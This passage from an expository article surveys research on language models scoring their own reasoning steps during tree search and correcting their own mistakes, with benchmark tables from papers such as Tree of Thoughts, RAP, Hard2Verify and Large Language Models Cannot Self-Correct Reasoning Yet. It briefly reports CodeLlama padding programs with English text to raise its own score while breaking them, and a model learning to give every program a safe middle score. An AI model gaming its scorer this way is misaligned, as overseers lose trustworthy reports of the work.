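Here is one round for the pens problem, with *k* = 2, *n* = 2 and invented probabilities. Both chains have two steps. The first correctly calculates 60 pens in all and 48 for the pupils, and scores 0.80. The second adds 16 and 3 instead of multiplying them, gets 19 pens for the pupils, and scores 0.60.

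| Chain | Candidate for step 3 | *P* | *C* | Step score, √(*PC*) | Chain score | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 − 48 = 12 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 76% |
| First | 60 − 48 = 22 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Second | 60 − 19 = 41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 15% |
| Second | 60 + 19 = 79 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 2% |

The last column uses a temperature of 0.125. Xie and colleagues started at 0.5 when they wanted many varied programs and halved the temperature after each step, which gives 0.125 at the third. If the search draws the correct subtraction first, the second survivor has a 65% chance of being 60 − 19 = 41 and a 25% chance of being the false 60 − 48 = 22. Over all possible draws, the false subtraction survives about 26% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the false subtraction would never survive, but 60 − 19 = 41 always would.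 That step is a valid subtraction from a wrong number, and only the low score of the earlier steps counts against it.

A product's bias against long chains does no harm here, because all the chains in a round have the same number of steps.

### What the extra computation bought

Xie and colleagues ran their main tests on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They kept five chains and sampled 16 next steps for each, so the model scored 80 candidates per round. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

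| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no search | 72.0% | 300 |
| One program from guided search | 80.2% | 27,700 |
| Majority vote, no search | 80.4% | 7,400 |
| Majority vote with guided search | 85.5% | 550,000 |

Guided search scored 8.2 points higher than a single program, but a plain majority vote matched that gain using about a quarter of the tokens. The best result used 74 times as many tokens as the majority vote.

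A fairer test used Llama-2 13B with a smaller search, so that both methods used a similar number of tokens. Guided search solved 46.1% of GSM8K problems with 12,600 tokens per problem, while voting solved 41.8% with 13,900. Guided search also did better on four other sets of mathematics problems, by 0.8 to 5.9 points. On two sets of commonsense questions, it did 0.4 points worse.

Xie and colleagues suggest that reasoning chains for commonsense questions are too short for the search to stop many errors from building up. With Codex, the gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points on problems with fewer than seven steps and 9.8 points on those with nine or more. The scores were also worse at separating right chains from wrong ones on commonsense questions, where both got nearly the same scores.

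Most of the gain from searching didn't depend on self-evaluation. With Codex on GSM8K, a search guided by generation probability alone solved 77.1% of problems, which accounts for 5.1 of the 8.2 points gained by using both scores. Self-evaluation alone reached only 74.5%, even though it separated right chains from wrong ones better than generation probability did, possibly because the top candidate out of 80 is often one that the score overrates. Combining the scores may help because they are less likely to both overrate the same step.

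A better model soon achieved as much without any search. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 solved 80.8% of GSM8K problems with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

### Trees of "sure", "maybe" and "impossible"

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate partial solutions in words. Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation is one step and leaves one fewer number.

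GPT-4 first lists candidates for the next equation. For each candidate, it tries a few combinations of the numbers that would be left and rates the chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rates every candidate three times. A program converts the ratings to scores, keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process until all the numbers in the puzzle are used.

These ratings are forecasts of whether the remaining numbers can make 24, not judgments of whether a step is correct. For example, the equation 4 + 9 = 13 is correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. The game suits this kind of rating unusually well because, with only two or three numbers left, a few trial calculations can often show whether 24 is still possible.

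On 100 fairly hard games in May 2023, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time with a step-by-step prompt. The tree search solved 45% when it kept only the best candidate at each step and 74% when it kept five. Extra computation alone can't explain the improvement. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 ordinary attempts at each game and counted a success if any worked, it solved only 49%, using slightly more output tokens than the search. Around 60% of the ordinary attempts had already gone wrong by the first equation, so comparing first equations could prevent many failures.

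Yao and colleagues also used different models for the two jobs.

| Proposes steps | Rates steps | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

The score fell 10 points when the weaker model replaced GPT-4 in rating steps and 43 points when it replaced GPT-4 in proposing them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, found the same pattern in open models. They simulated a generator that proposed a fixed share of promising steps and had Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B choose among them. On the Game of 24, the three models were almost equally good at choosing, but the larger Llama was much better than the smaller one at proposing steps. Tree search helped less on logic puzzles about who is lying, where it often did worse than a step-by-step prompt.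 Chen, Wang and colleagues think this is because each step in these puzzles has only two options, so there is less to search.

In mini crosswords, GPT-4's ratings helped the search on average but ruled out some correct answers. GPT-4 filled in one word at a time, and the program abandoned a branch as soon as GPT-4 rated any remaining clue impossible to fill. This search got 60% of words right, compared with 16% for a step-by-step prompt, and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct grid because it failed to recognize a rare word, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned this pruning off, the share of correct words fell to 42%, but the search came across the full solution to four puzzles, three of which it had failed to solve with pruning.

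### Returning to a step that scored badly

Beam search can't recover a chain once it has dropped it. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method long used in programs that play board games, can return to a neglected branch. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, applied it to language models under the name RAP. One model proposes the steps, predicts their results and supplies some of the rewards. The search repeats four phases:

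1. **Selection:** starting from the problem, the program follows the most promising branch until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion:** the model proposes several next steps from there and works out the result of each.
3. **Simulation:** the model continues to the end of a solution, taking the step with the highest reward each time.
4. **Back-propagation:** the program uses the rewards along this path to update its estimate of every step on it.

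In the selection phase, the program picks the step *a* from position *s* that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *Q* is the estimated future reward, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the program has tried the step, and *w* sets how much it explores. Suppose *w* is 1 and the program has visited a position ten times. It has tried one step eight times, with an estimated reward of 0.7, and another step twice, with an estimate of 0.5. The formula gives 1.24 for the first and 1.57 for the second, so the program next tries the step with the lower estimate. An unfairly low self-evaluation therefore delays a good step but needn't eliminate it.

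The self-evaluation reward is also an option probability, here the probability that the model answers "Yes" to a question such as "Is this reasoning step correct?" Hao and colleagues used this reward alone on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems in which the model has to prove or disprove a claim from listed facts. On GSM8K, where each step is a smaller question and its answer, they combined the model's judgment of whether the smaller question was useful with a measure of how often repeated answers to it agreed. The table shows their results with LLaMA-33B.

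| Task | Step-by-step prompt | Majority vote | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, right answers | 29.4% | 46.8% | 48.6% |
| PrOntoQA, right answers | 87.8% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| PrOntoQA, fully correct proofs | 64.8% | not applicable | 78.8% |

The proofs are the best evidence here that self-evaluation can improve the steps as well as the answers. The GSM8K comparison favors RAP because it compares ten rounds of search with ten sampled chains, and each round takes many more model calls than a chain. Combining the answers from all ten rounds raised RAP's score to 51.6%.

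Hao and colleagues also tested the search without the self-evaluation reward on 300 GSM8K problems. Self-evaluation raised accuracy by 6 points after one round of search, but by only 0.3 points after ten, or 1.3 points when they combined the answers from all ten. In the larger search, most of the improvement came from agreement between repeated answers.

RAP's most striking result came in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking coloured blocks, where LLaMA-33B with RAP beat GPT-4 with a step-by-step prompt. The rewards were the generation probability of each move and the number of goal conditions it met, without self-evaluation. In a comparison of rewards, RAP solved 88% of the problems with these two, 14% with self-evaluation alone, and 91% with all three. Hao and colleagues explain that judging a move in Blocksworld itself takes several steps of reasoning, while a mistake in a calculation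 is easier to recognize afterwards.

RAP's rewards cover only the current step and position. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes a later method, MASTER, in which the model gives each position a value after reading the whole solution so far and a validation of it.

### Why a weak score can still help

A search compares possible next steps for the same problem, usually from the same point in the solution. Any bias shared by the scores of these steps cancels out in the comparison, so poor calibration may not harm the search.

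Small advantages also compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and at each one the program chooses between a sound continuation and a flawed one that ruins the answer. Choosing at random produces a sound chain 3% of the time. A scorer that picks the sound step 60% of the time raises this to 8%. At 75% accuracy it rises to 24%, and at 90% to 59%.

The scores can guide the search only if they differ between steps. With nearly constant ratings like those in Theron's experiment, the program would mostly choose at random. Option probabilities vary continuously, so they can rank two steps that would both get a written "95%".

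AUROC isn't a reliable guide to how useful a score will be in a search. It usually pools steps from many problems, so a model can get a high AUROC by rating steps low on hard problems and high on easy ones, which doesn't help choose between two continuations of the same problem. A model can also rank continuations of the same problem well but get a low AUROC because it scores everything on some problems higher than everything on others.

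### When the search finds the scorer's mistakes

Step scores can't guide the search if the candidate steps are all alike. Xie and colleagues found almost no gain on tasks that Codex already did well, such as counting objects, where accuracy went from 96.7% to 96.8%. A confident model tends to repeat the same step even when sampled at a high temperature.

A second problem is that a model that misunderstands a question is likely to propose steps based on the misunderstanding and then rate them highly. When asked whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, Codex answered no because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. Each step looked reasonable, so it got a high score, but the dataset's answer is yes because Freya is a goddess of both war and love.

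A larger search can produce worse results because it raises the chance that the winner is a flawed step that the scorer overrates. Suppose a scorer gives one in ten flawed steps a top score, independently of the others. The chance that at least one flawed step gets a top score is 19% with two flawed candidates and 81% with 16.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a scorer has to be for tree search to help. They used CodeLlama-13B to write programs for GSM8K and database queries, and simulated scorers of different accuracy by scoring programs against the true answers and then reversing some of the scores. Their baseline, *re-ranking*, writes a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only at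 about 90%.

That threshold may not hold for other scorers and search methods. Each simulated mistake changed a perfect score to the worst possible one, or the worst to a perfect one, whereas a real scorer is often only slightly wrong. The tree search also gave each step the score of its highest-scoring simulated ending, which favours overrated programs. The searches by Yao and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues were less sensitive to scoring errors because they kept several candidates or averaged rewards.

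Still, CodeLlama-13B was far below any such threshold when it scored its own programs. Given one right and one wrong GSM8K program, it preferred the right one 62% of the time. It solved 39.4% of the problems without any search, 39.7% with re-ranking and 41.0% with tree search. Tree search was so slow that Chen, White and colleagues tried it on only 100 problems. With a perfect scorer, it reached 73%. On Spider, a set of database questions, the model got 62.3% right without search but only 55.5% with self-scored tree search. Adding external verification, by running each query and showing the model the results, raised tree search to 62.5% and re-ranking to 65.5%.

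In one method from the same experiments, CodeLlama repeatedly revised its best program and kept whichever version it scored highest. It often added explanations in ordinary English instead of fixing the program. The explanations raised the score because they shared words with the question, but they also stopped the program from running. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 10.2%.

Even scorers trained for the job have this weakness. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) guided beam search with process reward models and value models built from Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They counted a problem as solved if any of the finished chains was right. With one chain on GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat ordinary sampling by more than 20 points. With 32 chains, it fell about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on the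 harder MATH problems.

Yu and colleagues looked at failed searches guided by value models. In 77% to 89% of them, the language model had written at least one partial chain that could still reach the right answer, but the search had discarded every such chain based on the value model's scores. Their measure somewhat favours ordinary sampling, since someone with 32 different answers still has to work out which is right, but the search was still discarding good chains. A model's untrained self-evaluations are unlikely to do better than the value models.

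### Making the search less sure of its scores

One remedy is to let the scores influence the choice without deciding it. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, sample one step at a time and accept it with a probability that depends on two scores. One is *V*, the chance that the step is correct, and the other is *Q*, the chance that the chain will go on to reach the right answer:

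$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = V^{\alpha}\, Q^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α sets how much to trust the scores. With α = 1, a step with *V* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0.5 has a 45% chance of acceptance. If the program rejects five steps in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. The model writes several complete chains this way, and a majority vote decides the answer. An overrated step can still be accepted, but it can't spread to every chain, as it might in a beam search.

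The second score deals with steps that are correct but useless. A model can restate the question or list its conditions indefinitely without making an error, and a search guided only by step correctness may rank these steps above a risky one that makes progress. In the pens problem, "each pupil gets 3 pens" is less likely to contain an error than any subtraction.

Fadeeva and colleagues report that the search method had higher average accuracy than voting or beam search for three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. But both scores came from separately trained verifiers, so the result supports the search method without showing that a model's own ratings are good enough to guide it.

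### Comparing candidates instead of rating them

If a search only needs to rank partial solutions, the model can compare them directly instead of scoring each one. Tree of Thoughts used a version of this for tasks where partial solutions are hard to score. To write a short passage, GPT-4 drafted five plans, compared them and voted five times for the best. Human readers compared the resulting passages with ones from a step-by-step prompt, and preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage in 41 of 100 cases and the other in 21.

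*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, March 2026) tested comparison more thoroughly, on complete solutions instead of steps. Models rating their own solutions one at a time from 1 to 10 often gave nearly all of them top marks. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct, and gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10. It then chose a program that passed the examples but was too slow. When it compared solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one that used a faster method.

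Comparing every pair would take 120 calls for 16 solutions, so V1 runs something like a chess tournament. Every solution first gets a minimum number of comparisons. After that, the program mostly pairs solutions with similar records, because those results are the hardest to predict. In each comparison the model gives both solutions a mark from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one:

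$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\!\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\; \tau\right)$$

Here *r* is a mark, *v* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and τ is now a small minimum weight. If a solution beats one rival 9 to 6 and loses to another 8 to 9, the weights are 3/9 and 1/9. Its score is 0.75, although it won only half its comparisons.

The table compares choosing solutions by separate ratings with choosing them by comparison. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem for the first two rows and eight for the last.

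| Model and task | Separate ratings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, programming contests (CodeContests) | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 28.3% | 33.3% |

Taking the first attempt solved 26.3% of the software bugs. Separate ratings added 2 points to that, and comparison added 7. Comparison also did better for the same number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem for writing and checking combined, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming tasks with comparison and about 33% with separate ratings. How the pairs were chosen mattered less. On one set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with the tournament and 72.5% with random pairs.

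Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time. On one programming benchmark it solved 53.9%, while a copy trained to rate programs separately solved 47.4%. The training had to guard against a familiar failure. Without a rule that rewarded only marks close to the truth, the model learned to give every program a safe middle score. (DeepSeekMath-V2 similarly searches among its own proofs after training to grade them.)

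These results don't show that comparison would work as well for single steps. Two finished programs can differ in ways that are easy to see, such as their method or speed, while two half-finished chains of reasoning may differ by only one number. Comparing steps would also require a tournament at every step instead of one at the end. And a comparison always produces a winner, even when every candidate is wrong, so deciding when to stop searching still requires a reliable absolute rating.

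## Can a model find its own mistakes without outside help?

A search can rank candidate solutions against each other, but a model reviewing a single finished solution has nothing to compare it with. It has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step and fix it. In the pens example, that means doubting the answer of 11, tracing it back to 60 − 48 = 22 and correcting the 22 to 12. Doing this without outside feedback is called *intrinsic self-correction*.

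Whether a review helps depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it spoils. Suppose a share *a* of a model's answers start out right, and the review repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,f - a\,b$$

If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and then fixes half of its wrong answers, its accuracy rises by 2.5 points. Changing about 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain, so false alarms matter more as models improve.

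### Early gains that relied on the answer key

By 2023, several papers had reported that models solved more problems after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of this improvement to the use of an answer key to decide when to stop. They had models answer a question, then review their answer and try again for up to two rounds. In one version, as in some of the earlier papers, a program stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the key, while in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

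| Model and task | First answer | After two reviews | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Using the answer key keeps a review from spoiling a right answer, but it also shows the model which answers to change. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds. The same guessing would raise GPT-4's score to 91%, higher than GPT-4 reached by reviewing its own answers.

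Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row of the table. GPT-4 solved 13 fewer of the 200 GSM8K problems. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell much further, from 62% to 36.5%. None of the three wordings of the review prompt raised accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2.

Huang and colleagues found two other sources of inflated gains. In an earlier experiment that asked the model to write text using a given list of words, the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before review and 75.1% after it. The other source was extra computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's GSM8K answers reached 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

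### Finding an error and fixing it

A model reviewing its own reasoning could fail because it can't find an error or because it can't fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates these failures using BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of simple task, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first error in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program labelled most of the solutions to the fifth task, closing brackets in the right order.

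The models did much worse than the people. GPT-4, the best of the five, correctly identified the exact step with the error, or correctly reported no error, on 53% of solutions when it judged one step at a time. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, was right on 24%.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. A program removed the wrong step, had PaLM 2 write replacements until one differed from the original, and had it finish the solution from there. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen locations.

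| Task | Errors PaLM 2 located itself | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 16% | 24% | 12% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 28% | 44% | 20% |
| Logical deduction | 38% | 37% | 22% |
| Arithmetic | 22% | 18% | 11% |
| Closing brackets | 14% | 18% | 5% |

(The first column also counts solutions that PaLM 2 correctly passed as free of errors.)

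Giving the model the true location of an error made repairs 1.7 to 3.5 times as common as giving it a random location, so finding the error was a real obstacle. But the title's "can correct them" overstates the result, because even with the true location, at least 56% of the wrong answers on each task stayed wrong. The process also spoiled up to 11% of the initially correct answers, depending on the task. Tyen and colleagues simulated error locators of different quality and estimated that, on most tasks, a locator would have to be right about 60–70% of the time before repairs outweighed losses.

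Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and agreed that feedback was the weak point of self-correction. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after training, often on more than 100,000 examples. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) is a recent example of the training approach.

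The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list.

### Noticing an error without false alarms

More recent models still raise many false alarms. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Each model judged its own answer, and if it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first error and resumed from just before it. The researchers first used one judgment per round, then nine judgments combined by different rules.

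| When the program treats an answer as wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment finds it wrong | 68% | 67% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine | 95% | 31% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine | 70% | 70% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine | 35% | 95% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Making the rule stricter or looser only trades missed errors for false alarms. By the formula above, every version lowers a model's accuracy if more than about 37% of its initial answers are right. Taking the majority of nine judgments was hardly better than using one, which suggests that the models mostly repeat the same misjudgments.

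Samanta and colleagues limited the damage by going back to the model's first answer in two situations. The first was when the model judged its answer wrong but couldn't name a faulty step. Of the answers in these runs that had started out right, 51% ended up wrong. The second was when a run used up all its rounds, where the figure was 77%. Going back in both situations produced a net gain in nearly every round.

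A high detection rate means little unless we also know how often the model calls correct solutions incorrect. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) had three older models judge their own wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 called 82% of them incorrect, DeepSeek-Chat 57% and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. But Li didn't test any correct solutions, so GPT-3.5 may have called most solutions incorrect whether or not they were.

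### Locating the wrong step

Models trained to reason at length are far better at locating errors in the solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports accuracies between 64% and 92% on the five tasks for OpenAI's o3, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 51% on word sorting and the ordinary version only 3%, but the two scored about the same on arithmetic and object tracking. However, PaLM 2 wrote all the solutions, so the results show progress only in checking another model's work.

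Samanta and colleagues tested how well models locate errors in their own solutions, using only answers known to be wrong. When a model wrote one complete step at a time, it picked the first error or an earlier step in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when it wrote ordinary running text. Models reached the right answer two to four times as often when they continued from a point before the error as when they continued from a point after it.

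These percentages are less certain than they look. Three stronger models supplied the reference locations of the mistakes, and all three agreed on only 51% of the step-by-step solutions. Picking a step before the reference step also counts as a success, although the larger models' choices clustered around it.

### Repairing a known error

Newer results on repair are less encouraging than those of Tyen and colleagues. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini was shown its wrong solutions and told they were wrong, and it repaired 16.9% of them. Highlighting the suspect words raised this to 19.9%, close to the result of highlighting the actual errors. One likely reason for the small gain is that GPT-4o-mini could still see the faulty solution, whereas the program in the PaLM 2 experiment deleted the wrong step and required a different one.

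A model can also repair an answer without recognising that it was wrong. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its errors in Li's test, but repaired 29% when told to check its solution and correct any errors, probably by solving some problems again from scratch. Adding hints about where the error was, based on the model's own guesses, cut this to 13% and lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 27% to 15%. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 8 errors with hints and 5 without, but it had made only 30 errors.

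Small models gain little even from seeing the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic. Each model saw its own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points, and longer hints tended to help less.

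Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the answer is unlikely to succeed without it. The test favours the models, since they retried only questions they had got wrong and so couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. But a model could be bad at writing a useful hint without revealing the answer and still be reasonably good at repairing a step. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that a range of open models often correct errors that researchers plant in their reasoning chains, just by continuing to write.

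### Checking olympiad proofs

Most of these experiments used problems with short answers. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) instead used proofs that a grader has to follow line by line. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled 1,860 steps with access to the official solutions. Each solution then went through three rounds of review, and the work took more than 500 hours in total.

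A step counted as correct only if it was true and properly justified, and any step that relied on an earlier error counted as wrong. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

| Checker | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions noticed | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 94% | 63% |
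| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 91% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 80% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 59% | 26% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 16% | 1% |

Even GPT-5 detected that a solution was flawed far more often than it could locate the error. The last column shows results when the models had to give the number of the first wrong step directly. GPT-5 and Gemini did better when they had to judge every step and a program picked out the first one they had marked incorrect.

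The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step, right or wrong. Models that were better at solving such problems were generally better at checking them, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker needs some ability to solve the problems in order to catch errors. Many of the errors are omissions, which leave no false calculation for a checker to find. In one solution, Gemini claimed a general result but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude left out a branch of a case analysis. ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both solutions.

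Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's score, which combines the first two columns of the table, from 61 at the lowest reasoning setting to 75 at the highest. Taking a majority of up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b brought no improvement, much like the nine judgments in the experiment by Samanta and colleagues.

Pandit and colleagues also looked at how the three models judged their own solutions. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so the cause may be that Gemini's errors are harder to spot, not that Gemini is lenient towards its own text. All three models, including Claude itself, caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions.

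### Whether checking is easier than solving

The case for self-correction rests largely on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is clearly true for some problems. In *SAT*, a standard computer science problem, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Twenty variables allow about a million combinations, but checking one combination only requires going through the list.

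Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues compared SAT with other tasks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026). The table shows SAT alongside multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level problems. "Repaired" and "spoiled" are percentages of all questions.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT repaired / spoiled | HLE accuracy | HLE repaired / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
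| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 32.5 / 2.1 | 9.5% → 12.5% | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 17.9 / 0 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 14.5 / 0.4 | 13.5% → 20.0% | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97% → 100% | 3.0 / 0 | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and spoiled almost no right ones, as we would expect if they can recognise a valid solution. Accuracy also rose on HLE, but there Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be guessing again more than finding mistakes. It changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose because only 11% of its answers were right to begin with.

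Word problems fall in between. In the pens example, a checker can reject the answer of 11 without redoing the solution, because two colleagues with 11 pens each and 48 pens for the pupils make 70, and the teacher had only 60. But if the model misreads the question and shares the last 12 pens among three people, counting the teacher, it will answer 4. A checker that misreads the question the same way will accept this answer, because 3 × 4 + 48 = 60.

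Shared errors of this kind limit what self-checking can add. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of a checker as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 70% of its answers right and its check accepts 90% of those and 60% of the wrong ones, 78% of the accepted answers are right, a benefit of 8 points. If the check accepts 90% of both, the benefit is zero. Among 21 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, self-checking brought the smallest benefit, and models that solved more problems didn't benefit more from it. The benefit was small even on the logic puzzles, including a form of SAT, so part of the improvement Stav and colleagues saw may come from a second attempt rather than from the check.

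Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence that checking steps is easier than producing them for proofs too. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right with the share it later judged correctly, and the second was nearly always higher. But this is a very low bar, because a checker that accepts every step would score exactly the same as the solver. Over the whole set, Llama-3.3-70B missed nine in ten of the wrong steps, yet it agreed with the annotators on 61% of all steps, more than the 58% that were correct.

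A better test is to have a model check proofs by stronger solvers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on judging olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of valid proofs it accepted and the share of invalid proofs it rejected. Qwen3.5-35B scored 77% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88%, a modest gap for models of such different size.

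The smaller models scored lower mainly because they accepted flawed proofs. In one case, gpt-oss-120b repeated an invalid argument about inequalities while checking it, then approved the proof. In another, it supplied a missing justification itself and passed the proof as if the justification had been there. Naik and colleagues made use of this tendency by writing a prompt that tells the model to repair the proof first, and to reject it if the repair was substantial. Twelve such prompts together exposed nearly all of 140 known errors, but some of them also rejected up to 37% of valid proofs. Using a second set of prompts, and accepting a proof if at least 8 of 12 verdicts were favourable, raised the smaller models' scores by up to 9 points. Choosing those prompts and the threshold required proofs that people had already graded, so this improvement also depended on outside help.

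## Why do models miss errors in their own text that they catch elsewhere?

Current models still miss many of their own mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten AI agents that work at a computer's command line. The agents checked their work almost every time but missed, on average, nearly four in ten of their own wrong solutions.

A model's miss rate doesn't show why it missed the errors. The model may be unable to recognise the error in anyone's text. Whatever caused the mistake may also make it look right to the model. The training data may have contained few examples of writers correcting themselves. Or the model may treat text differently when it is presented as the model's own.

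### The same error in two places

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whether the user or the model wrote each part. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these markers to put the same error in two places. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1, and "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in its own reply.

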